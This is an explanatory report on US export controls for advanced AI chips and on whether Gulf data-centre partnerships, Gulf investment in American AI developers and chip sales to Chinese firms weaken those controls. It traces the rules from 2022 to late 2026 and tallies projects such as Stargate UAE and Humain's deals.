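# AI companies' partnerships with Gulf and Chinese actors, and their effect on US chip export controls

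## What do US chip export controls restrict, and what would it mean to weaken them?

The United States restricts foreign sales of the most powerful AI chips. Companies need the US government's permission to export them to China, Saudi Arabia and several dozen other countries. The US introduced the rules in 2022, mainly to keep Chinese developers from training and running the strongest AI models on American hardware.

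American companies do business with some of the governments and firms that US chip export controls cover. AI developers and chip makers are building data centres with the Gulf states, mainly the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Those states have also invested in American AI developers through their sovereign wealth funds. Chip makers also sell to Chinese firms. Critics think these partnerships weaken the export controls. Supporters think they tie rich countries to American technology and keep Chinese suppliers out. It is hard to judge who is right, partly because people use "weaken" to mean several different things.

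### The chips, and how far US law reaches

Advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia's GB300, are processors that train or run AI models and are powerful enough to fall under the export controls. A developer trains a large model on thousands of these chips at once, then needs more to serve its users. Its supply of computing capacity, or compute, therefore limits how capable its models can be and how many people can use them. The industry measures compute in chips or in the megawatts of power a data centre can draw.

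Few companies can make such chips. Nvidia designs most of those on the market, and AMD is its nearest American rival. Neither runs its own factories, so Taiwan's TSMC manufactures their most advanced processors, which are then packaged with memory. A chip bound for Riyadh may never enter the United States, but US law still covers it under the "foreign direct product rule", which applies US controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment.

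Chip factories must also check who designed the chips they make. Without this check, a Chinese designer could have a Taiwanese factory make the kind of chip it cannot buy from Nvidia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export rules within the US Commerce Department, set out the requirements for chip manufacturers and packagers in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer, the factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip. The factory has only a few ways to show otherwise, and BIS narrowed them in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

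### How a licence works

In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress gave the president power over chip exports and directed him to use it mainly through the Commerce Department. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a control list of sensitive items, decides which need an export licence, and pursues violators, according to the Government Accountability Office's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). On the list, code 3A090 covers advanced AI chips and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The suffix ".a" marks the more powerful chips and computers.

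Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The rules cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a single country, so a rack of servers transferred between two firms in Dubai can need a licence even if it never leaves the city.

The seller applies to BIS for a licence, and the State, Defense and Energy departments also review the application, S&P Global reported. BIS can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions, such as limits on who may use the chips. It can also notify a single company by letter that a particular export now needs a licence. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, has said that such letters do not necessarily go through the same review by other departments.

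A licence requirement still allows exports that BIS approves. Even for China, BIS has opened a licensing route for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, with a 25% cut for the US government, as Centre Law Group described in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*. A licence also does not guarantee that chips will be delivered or used. A company can announce a data centre before it has a licence, hold a licence for chips that TSMC has not yet made, or receive chips before it has the electricity to run them.

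BIS sorts countries into groups and uses the same groups to set export rules for different products. A:5 holds the most favoured countries. D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:5 those under US arms embargoes. A country can be in several groups, and China is in D:1, D:4 and D:5. The current list, BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, puts Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman in D:4. The UAE was also in D:4 until July 2026, when BIS moved it to A:5. Malaysia is in no D group. The Gulf states came under the chip rules because they were in D:4, which was created to address missile technology, not data centres.

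### The rules from 2022 to 2026

BIS issued the first controls, which targeted China, on 7 October 2022. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), the American chip makers' trade body, said they were meant to limit the development and production in China of certain chips and chipmaking equipment. The rule also restricted what China could buy. Restricting both production and purchases matters because a country that cannot buy advanced AI chips has a strong reason to try to build them.

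The 2022 rule left obvious ways around it. A Chinese company could buy chips through a foreign subsidiary, or a trader in a third country could order them and send them on. In October 2023 BIS published two extensions to the rule, which took effect that November. It brought the Gulf under the controls by requiring licences for destinations in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in the favoured groups A:5 or A:6.

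The other extension was the headquarters rule, which requires a seller to get a licence to supply any firm whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another D:5 country, wherever the firm itself is. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore covered. Lawyers asked in 2023 whether a firm could have more than one "ultimate parent", and the law firm Baker McKenzie noted in 2026 that BIS had still not settled the question. The answer could determine whether sellers need a licence to supply a joint venture with several large owners.

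Neither extension covered remote access, the use of chips over a network by someone in another country. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese developers could therefore still rent chips in Malaysia that they could not buy there.

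In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration went much further with its AI Diffusion Rule, which expanded the licence requirement for the most powerful chips to cover exports worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, the rule exempted 18 allies, capped exports to about 120 countries, and barred exports to adversaries such as China and Russia. The Gulf states and Malaysia were in the capped middle tier.

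The quotas were set in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Each middle-tier country could receive 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip has a TPP of about 15,800, so the quota equalled about 50,000 H100s. Large cloud companies could build beyond the quota with special authorisation. An American company with that authorisation had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. The rule also added the first controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without training it.

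Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and Kessler told his enforcement staff not to enforce it. BIS argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". It promised a replacement.

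Replacing the AI Diffusion Rule took a year and a half, and the rule stayed on the books throughout. In March 2026, Commerce withdrew a draft that would again have required US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). GAO concluded in May 2026 that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and that the press release announcing it would not be enforced was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

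In practice, the law was again roughly what it had been in 2023. BIS enforced the licence requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, with the same exceptions for favoured countries. It also enforced the headquarters rule, as it confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Saudi firm still needed a licence for its GB300s, but a Malaysian-owned firm in Kuala Lumpur did not.

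That contrast lasted until 19 November 2026, when BIS put *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) into force. The rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. It requires licences for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion too high. Diversion is the physical movement of chips to a person or place that the rules do not allow. Firms with an American parent are exempt in those countries if the seller reports the transaction.

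The same rule covers rented compute. A seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that gives a company with a Chinese parent more than 12 million TPP of compute, equivalent to about 760 H100s. That is a small fraction of a large modern data centre.

The table shows what a locally owned private buyer needed, at each stage, to receive the most powerful chips.

| Buyer's country | October 2022 rule | 2023 rules | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | After May 2025 | December 2026 |
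|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Licence | Licence | Licence, normally refused | Licence | Licence |
| Saudi Arabia | Nothing | Licence | Licence, under a quota | Licence | Licence |
| UAE | Nothing | Licence | Licence, under a quota | Licence | Licence, unless BIS has approved the buyer by name |
| Malaysia | Nothing | Nothing | Licence, under a quota | Nothing | Licence |
| United Kingdom | Nothing | Nothing | Exempt | Nothing | Nothing |

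### What the controls are for

Both administrations have aimed to deny compute to China. BIS described the 2022 and 2023 rules as limits on China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture chips "critical for military advantage". In the November 2026 rule, BIS is more specific about the danger, citing fears of models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, coordinated cyber-espionage or disinformation. The rule's new limit on renting compute exempts recommender systems run by online shops and social media companies, so BIS is evidently not trying to cut Chinese firms off from all computing on American chips.

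A second aim was to keep the largest AI systems in the United States and allied countries. A government can inspect, protect or shut down a data centre on its own territory far more easily than one abroad, and model weights may be easier to steal elsewhere. The AI Diffusion Rule wrote this aim into law through quotas and percentages. The Trump administration dropped both and puts more weight on spreading American technology. When BIS announced the November 2026 rule, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it described the United States as committed to promoting "the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commerce. Anyone who faults a Gulf data centre for its location is therefore applying a standard that the current government has largely given up, though the standard may still be right.

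Chips also give Washington something to bargain with. In *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, lawyers at Jenner & Block expected the Trump administration to use new restrictions as leverage in trade and other negotiations. The Biden rule let a middle-tier government double its quota by signing a security agreement with the United States. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS may respond to a country that tolerates evasion by imposing import restrictions or new licence requirements, or by moving it to a more restrictive country group.

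These aims can conflict. The US government can use chips as a bargaining tool only if it is willing to sell some, and every large sale abroad puts computing capacity outside the United States.

### Four tests

"Weakening the controls" could mean defeating any of these aims or changing the law itself. That gives four questions to ask about any partnership, and a yes to any of them means the partnership fails that test.

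1. Does it let chips or compute reach Chinese developers?
2. Does it narrow what the law covers?
3. Does it move capacity out of US control?
4. Does it reduce US bargaining power?

Test 1 is about the compute Chinese developers actually get, whether through diversion, remote access, or sales licensed by BIS. Licensed sales count because a legal shipment provides as much compute as a smuggled one.

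Test 2 can be applied by comparing the text of the rules before and after a change, but the result depends heavily on the starting point. The 2023 rules are a fairer baseline than the AI Diffusion Rule, because BIS never enforced the latter, and nearly everything since May 2025 looks like a retreat against it. Compared with the 2023 rules, the November 2026 rule widens the controls, while the July 2026 rule narrows them by giving named buyers in the UAE licence-free access. A partnership fails this test only if it helped cause the change, which is harder to show than the change itself.

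Control in test 3 is a matter of degree. The US government has less control over a campus in Abu Dhabi that an American company owns and runs than over one in Texas, but much more than over one that a Gulf state firm runs for itself. One party may own the chips, another may operate them, and a third may have police who can enter the building.

Test 4 is the hardest to apply, because export controls give the US bargaining power only if it is prepared to relax them in return for concessions, so a sale that wins a real concession is not a loss of power. Much depends on whether the US can still withhold chips afterwards. If the buyer needs a new licence for each batch, Washington can refuse the next one. Revoking standing access would be much more awkward diplomatically.

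Suppose that in early 2026 an American cloud company built a data centre in Saudi Arabia, obtained a licence for 20,000 chips, and rented them only to American and Saudi customers. The deal passes tests 1 and 2 because no compute reached a Chinese developer and the law covered as much as before. It fails test 3, at least in part, because the chips are in Saudi Arabia when they could have been in Texas. Whether it passes test 4 depends on what the Saudis gave in return.

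If the same data centre were in Virginia and the company rented 5,000 of the chips to a Chinese developer, test 3 would no longer be a problem, because the whole installation would be under American jurisdiction. But the deal would fail test 1 outright, even though no chips would leave the country.

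## Who is building AI data centres in the Gulf, and on what terms?

Most big AI data-centre projects in the Gulf pair a state-backed local company with American ones. In the UAE the local company is usually G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company. In Saudi Arabia it is Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign fund launched in May 2025. Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD all have deals with at least one of the two.

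Different companies can supply a data centre's land and electricity, put up the building, buy the chips, run the machines and rent the finished capacity. How the partners divide these jobs affects how much control the US keeps over a site. A company that runs the machines can see which customers are using them and cut one off, while a company that only rents some of the capacity can do little more than leave. The host government usually also makes promises to Washington, such as keeping China out or investing in the United States.

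### Microsoft's stake in G42

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. To get the deal, G42 cut some of the ties to China that had worried US officials. It removed Huawei equipment from its operations and moved computing work onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Huawei sells network equipment and designs AI chips that compete with Nvidia's, so removing its equipment made G42 more dependent on American suppliers.

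Microsoft said that a binding agreement with the US and UAE governments, which it called the first of its kind, backed the investment. Microsoft also gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology, which gave a private company part of a regulator's job. It has good reason to do this properly, because it could lose its own licences if the technology leaked to China. But Microsoft is also G42's shareholder and supplier, so reporting a serious breach would damage its own investment.

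The Biden administration gave permission to ship chips separately from the investment, later in 2024, and only for Microsoft's own facility in the UAE, according to GZERO Media's *Microsoft gets OK to send chips to the UAE*, which cited Axios. The conditions barred China, Chinese officials and anyone under US sanctions from using the facility.

Microsoft exported, owned and operated the chips, which is about as much American control as chips on foreign soil can have. In November 2025 Microsoft said it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020, in the UAE and was using them to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. That is a small number compared with the later plans, but these chips were already in use.

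Microsoft has much less control over G42 itself, and its seat on the board did not change who controls the company. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Its other investors include Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, and Silver Lake, an American private equity firm. TNW relayed a Bloomberg report that G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority of the company to American firms, because its current right to buy chips without a licence lasts only until about April 2027. G42 would not comment, and Bloomberg's sources said nobody had made a final decision. A sale would change who controls the largest builder of AI data centres in the UAE.

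### Stargate UAE and the 5-gigawatt campus

When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and UAE governments unveiled a far larger project. The planned campus would cover 10 square miles and have 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, making it the largest outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Under the plan, G42 will build the campus and several American companies will help operate it, with power from nuclear, solar and gas plants. At full capacity, it could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

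Stargate UAE, the first part of the campus, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI at a cost of about $30 billion. It is named after Stargate, a joint venture in which OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank build AI infrastructure. Khazna, a G42 subsidiary, constructs the buildings, and Nvidia supplies the chips. When the partners announced the project, they said that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

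It is less clear who will own the chips. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the export of up to 35,000 GB300s to G42 and the same number to Humain. The UAE's permission thus went to the Emirati company, although American companies are supposed to run the machines. G42 (2025) said it would install the chips under its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, which it described as approved under Commerce and BIS guidelines. G42 has also agreed to let US officials monitor its clusters.

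American companies are the main tenants. The Commerce Department said the campus's computing capacity was reserved for the largest US cloud companies ("hyperscalers") and for cloud providers that the governments approve. The wider partnership allows the UAE up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year, and Reuters reported in May 2025 that a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies.

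Most users may live outside the UAE, since the campus is meant to serve a region within 3,200 km, where nearly half the world's population lives. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the finished Stargate cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported that Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, has presented AI services as a possible export business for the country. For the export controls, the tenant matters more than where the users live, because the tenant decides whom to serve. OpenAI could cut off an Emirati ministry that used models OpenAI runs in Abu Dhabi, but if G42 rented out its own share of the chips, G42 would decide whether to cut off a customer.

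In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Peng Xiao has also promised that G42 will match in the United States whatever it builds in the UAE. G42 already has American sites, including a supercomputer in New York that it ranked 20th in the world in late 2025.

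The matching promise matters for test 3, whether a partnership moves capacity out of US control. If Emirati money pays for a new megawatt in Texas for every megawatt in Abu Dhabi, the United States loses less, and perhaps nothing, provided nobody else would have paid for the one in Texas. American data centres have plenty of other investors, so some of the matching capacity would probably have been built anyway.

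The campus may not end up on a single site. After the war with Iran began in February 2026, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target and showing a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has also targeted.

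Six people told Reuters that by September the UAE was revising its plans. The first phase would go ahead with some added protection, and the remaining capacity would probably be spread across the country. Officials were also considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review. A dispersed network would be harder to bomb, but it might also be harder to inspect, since American staff or auditors would have more sites to cover.

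Construction of the first 200 megawatts is finished, but the capacity is not yet in use. In December 2026 Khazna announced that it had completed the two buildings and was starting commissioning, in which engineers test the power, cooling and other systems before handing a site over to its users, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. G42 had planned to have this capacity running in 2026, and the announcement came about three weeks before the end of the year. MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) gives a total of 300 megawatts because it includes a separate 100-megawatt site in the emirate of Ajman, which Khazna was preparing to hand over.

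The finished buildings may not have all their chips yet. Peng Xiao said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring the 200 megawatts online, but there is no confirmed count of the chips that have arrived. The 35,000 chips approved in November 2025 were probably too few to fill both buildings. At about 2.3 kilowatts per Blackwell chip, the figure in Humain's latest plan, they would need only about 80 megawatts. Since July 2026, G42 has been able to buy the rest without a licence.

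### Humain and its partners

Humain has a similar role in Saudi Arabia. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's main sovereign fund, holds 51% of it, and Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, holds the other 49%. Aramco contributed about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, as well as AI and digital assets, for its stake, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). Humain plans to have 3 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity by 2030.

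Humain's announcements overlap, so they are easy to double-count. In May 2025 Nvidia announced that Humain would build up to 500 megawatts of data centres over five years, with several hundred thousand Nvidia chips. The first phase would be a supercomputer with 18,000 GB300s. Nvidia presented the data centres as a base for "sovereign" AI models, which usually means models that a country trains or runs under its own control.

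In November 2025 Humain announced that it would develop a 500-megawatt facility with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI would also be its partner in launching the first cluster, made up of the same 18,000 chips. According to Humain's press release, *HUMAIN expands strategic partnership with NVIDIA*, the chips would be used to train future versions of Grok, xAI's model, and run it for users. At least part of the computing power that Nvidia had promoted as a base for sovereign AI would therefore serve an American developer. The release does not make clear whether these are the same 500 megawatts as in May.

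That month Humain also raised its overall target to as many as 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, some of them in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. Hours later the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000, about 6% of that number. Humain needs no export licence for chips it installs in the United States, so the approval covered a larger share of the chips planned for Saudi Arabia, but still a small one. Humain will need further US approval for the rest.

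Amazon's part of the November announcements gives an American company more control. TechAfrica News (2025) reported that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is to deploy and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in an "AI Zone" in Riyadh. AWS would run the machines in Saudi Arabia much as Microsoft does in the UAE. Its customers could be Saudi, American or from elsewhere, but AWS would have to check who they were.

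In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced the most detailed plan, which is also one of the smallest, at up to 84 megawatts and about 27,000 chips. The first phase, starting in the last quarter of 2026, is 14 megawatts with about 6,000 Blackwell chips. The second is 70 megawatts with about 21,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips. Of the 70 megawatts, 50 are for an unnamed American customer, targeted for June 2027, and 20 are for Humain's own cloud service a month or two later. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) took this breakdown from the Emirati newspaper The National, which added that both Vera Rubin projects still depended on final agreements.

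About 60% of the 84 megawatts would go to one American customer. Humain has not said whether the plan counts towards its earlier targets. If it does, the plan amounts to less than 5% of the 600,000 chips, a year into a three-year programme. The November 2025 approval was for GB300s, which are Blackwell chips, so the Vera Rubin chips may need a new licence.

Humain's partnership with AMD provides the clearest evidence of working capacity. They announced the $10 billion collaboration in May 2025, and AMD expected the first large systems to be active by early 2026. On 31 August 2026, AMD, Humain and the network equipment maker Cisco announced that systems with AMD's MI355X chips were live in Saudi Arabia and serving Humain's customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In this case Humain is the cloud provider,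 so it decides who can use the American chips. Its foreign customers matter for test 1, which also covers remote access.

Humain also has partnerships with other cloud companies. Business Wire's *Together AI e HUMAIN formano una partnership strategica* (2026) announced that Together AI, based in San Francisco, had agreed to work with Humain on infrastructure and cloud services in Saudi Arabia. Nebius, an AI cloud provider based in Amsterdam, signed a preliminary agreement in October 2026 to take up to 50 megawatts at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea coast, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. Such companies rent capacity to their own customers, so Humain may know only that Nebius is its tenant, and Nebius has to find out who is using the chips.

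Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt had begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5 gigawatts at Oxagon by the start of September 2026, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reported that Humain was still seeking a contractor in October for another 100-megawatt data centre, in Riyadh, estimated to cost $1 billion.

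The Saudi state is also financing much of the infrastructure that AI chips need. In November 2026 its National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. About $293 million is for chips that will use roughly 25 megawatts. The other $373 million is for substations, transmission lines and grid connections that could eventually support 1 gigawatt, forty times as much. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) interprets this as a bet that electricity connections will become scarcer than chips. That is plausible, but a more ordinary explanation is that power lines take years to build, so a country that hopes for a gigawatt of chips has to start on the grid before it knows how many it will get.

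Saudi Arabia's promises to Washington are harder to establish than the UAE's. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told Hancock that he expected Nvidia's deals with both G42 and Humain to survive the November 2026 departure of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, because they rest on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, also expected Nvidia to honour its existing contracts, but he expected more checks on who uses the chips and fewer showy new deals.

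### Qatar, and OpenAI's partnerships elsewhere

Qatar started later. In December 2025 Qai, an AI company owned by Qatar's sovereign fund, and the Canadian investor Brookfield announced a $20 billion joint venture to build AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad. Qatari companies, like Saudi ones, need a licence for advanced AI chips.

OpenAI's partnerships in Europe are much simpler. Stargate UAE was the first project in the company's OpenAI for Countries programme, and Norway and the United Kingdom followed in 2025. In Norway, OpenAI's partners were the British data-centre company Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker, who planned 230 megawatts of capacity near Narvik. In the UK, Nscale was to provide an initial 8,000 Nvidia chips. Both countries are close US allies, and local companies there need no licence to buy such chips, so neither government had to break with Huawei or promise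 Washington matching data centres in America to get them. The Gulf states accept those terms largely because the export controls cover their countries.

### How much has been built

The table shows how far the main projects had got by early December 2026. "Licensed" includes other forms of US permission, and "delivered" refers to chips.

| Project | Announced | Licensed | Delivered | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
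| Microsoft's own sites in the UAE | 2024 | Yes, from 2024 | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s by November 2025 | Yes |
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW, with 200 MW due in 2026 | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 in November 2025; no licence needed since July 2026 | No confirmed count | No; commissioning of the first 200 MW began in December 2026 |
| Rest of the UAE–US campus | 4 GW | No licence needed for G42 at present | None confirmed | No; plans under revision |
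| Humain and xAI | More than 500 MW, starting with 18,000 GB300s | Up to 35,000 GB300s for all of Humain's projects | No confirmed count | Not confirmed |
| Humain and Nvidia, October 2026 plan | Up to 84 MW, about 27,000 chips | Blackwell chips may fall under the 2025 approval; Vera Rubin unclear | No confirmed count; first phase due in late 2026 | Not confirmed |
| Humain and AMD | $10 billion | Licence required; amount not confirmed | MI355X systems, number not confirmed | Yes, since August 2026 at the latest |
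| Humain and AWS | Up to 150,000 Nvidia chips | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Humain and DataVolt at Oxagon | 1.5 GW | Not confirmed | None confirmed | No; first 100 MW under construction |

Licensing alone does not explain the long gap between the first column and the last. G42 waited six months for its first approval, from May to November 2025. It then took more than a year to finish the first two buildings, by which time it no longer needed a licence. Humain still needs a licence, and it is also short of finished sites.

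Most of the chips in these plans have not shipped yet, so the US government can still withhold them. On test 4, it has more leverage over Humain than over G42, because Humain has to apply again once it has used up its approvals, while G42 can keep ordering until its permission lapses or the US withdraws it.

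## What do Gulf investors gain by funding American AI developers?

Gulf investors own shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three American companies that train some of the world's strongest AI models. Their clearest gain so far has been financial. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-backed technology investor, had a paper profit of about $20 billion. The purchases also help the UAE and Qatar keep promises to invest in the United States. There is much less evidence that the investors have gained any influence over what the developers do.

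### Who owns what

MGX has the widest holdings. Abu Dhabi launched it with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners, and Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both G42 and MGX. In July 2026 it closed a $49 billion fund for AI companies, one of the largest investment funds ever, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). MGX has backed all three competing developers, so it can profit whichever does best.

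| Investor | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Several investments; co-led the $122 billion round of March 2026 | Co-led the $30 billion round of February 2026; joined the $65 billion round of May 2026; bought more at the listing | Joined the $20 billion round of January 2026 |
| Qatar Investment Authority | None known | Joined the $13 billion round of September 2025 and both 2026 rounds | Joined rounds in December 2024, September 2025 and January 2026 |
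| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | None known | None known | $3 billion in the January 2026 round |
| Kingdom Holding (Saudi Arabia) | None known | None known | Joined rounds in December 2024 and September 2025 |
| Oman Investment Authority | None known | None known | Joined the December 2024 round |

Kingdom Holding is the investment company of Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal. Gulf states own or back the other investors in the table.

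Developers usually announce the size of a round and name the main investors, but don't say how much each one invested. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) noted that xAI did not give individual amounts for that round. Zawya reported that Qatar's fund joined Anthropic's May 2026 round, but Anthropic (2026) did not list the fund among the significant investors, so its contribution was probably small for that round.

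MGX's profit allows a rough estimate of its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic sold shares in its IPO at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Arab News' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026) reports that an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg the firm's gain was $20 billion at the close on 19 November, when the shares stood at $97.17. At that price Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion, so a $20 billion gain means MGX owned at least 1.1% of the company, and somewhat more once the amount it originally invested is included.

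MGX's part in OpenAI's $122 billion round was also small. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). MGX was one of five firms that led the investment of about $10 billion more. Even if it had supplied half of that, its share of the round would have been only about 4%.

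Humain made the best-documented investment, putting $3 billion into xAI shortly before SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, took xAI over. Humain's shares became about 0.24% of the merged company, according to The Circuit's *Saudi Arabia’s Humain took $3 billion stake in xAI* (2026). Two Abu Dhabi companies, International Holding Company and Alpha Dhabi, had invested in SpaceX in 2022, Fortune (2026) reported, so the merger gave them an interest in an AI developer too.

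### Votes, board seats and US investment review

OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned no board seats or information rights for Gulf investors when they announced their 2026 funding rounds. Such rights could still exist, since investors in private companies often receive regular financial reports under unpublished contracts.

Votes could not give MGX much influence at Anthropic anyway. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, enough to outvote all the other shareholders combined. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally chooses a majority of the board. Amazon and Google expected to own 14.7% and 13.7% of Anthropic after the listing, mostly without votes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%,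 Google at 13.7%* (2026).

Humain called itself a "significant" minority shareholder in xAI. After xAI merged with SpaceX, Humain owned about 0.25% of SpaceX, far too little to swing a vote. Microsoft had much more influence over G42 because its stake came with a board seat and audit rights.

American law gives foreign funds a reason to stay passive. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for national security risks. It can impose conditions on a deal or ask the president to block it. Its oldest power covers investments that could give a foreign investor control, meaning the ability to decide important matters at a company, even if the investor never uses that ability. This power normally doesn't cover a stake of 10% or less held purely as a passive investment.

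In 2018 Congress let the committee review some investments that don't give the investor control. The business must deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and the investor must get a seat or observer's place on the board, access to secret technical information, or a role in decisions about the technology or data. A large AI developer probably qualifies. A fund that buys 1% of one can usually avoid review if it asks for nothing else, but not if it asks for a board seat.

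The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviewed G42's investment in Cerebras, an American designer of AI chips. The review delayed Cerebras's stock-market listing, and the committee cleared the investment in March 2025. Two months later, the Treasury announced a "Known Investor" pilot programme to speed up reviews for some foreign investors. The UAE had reportedly long lobbied for faster approvals, according to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*.

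The committee looks mainly at formal rights, so it can easily miss an investor who has influence because the developer hopes to raise more money from them later.

### Could the money buy influence in other ways?

A developer that expects to need billions more next year has good reason to keep its investors happy, regardless of their voting rights. The risk that investors gain influence this way is greatest when few others could replace them. OpenAI was not in that position in March 2026, when three technology companies supplied about 90% of the money it raised. But $35 billion of Amazon's share depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Because OpenAI could not count on receiving all of it, its smaller backers were somewhat more valuable.

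Anthropic depends on Gulf money even less. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of that in October 2026, before the listing brought in more. It has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on compute, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more. It will probably have to raise money again, but as a listed company it can now sell shares to almost anyone.

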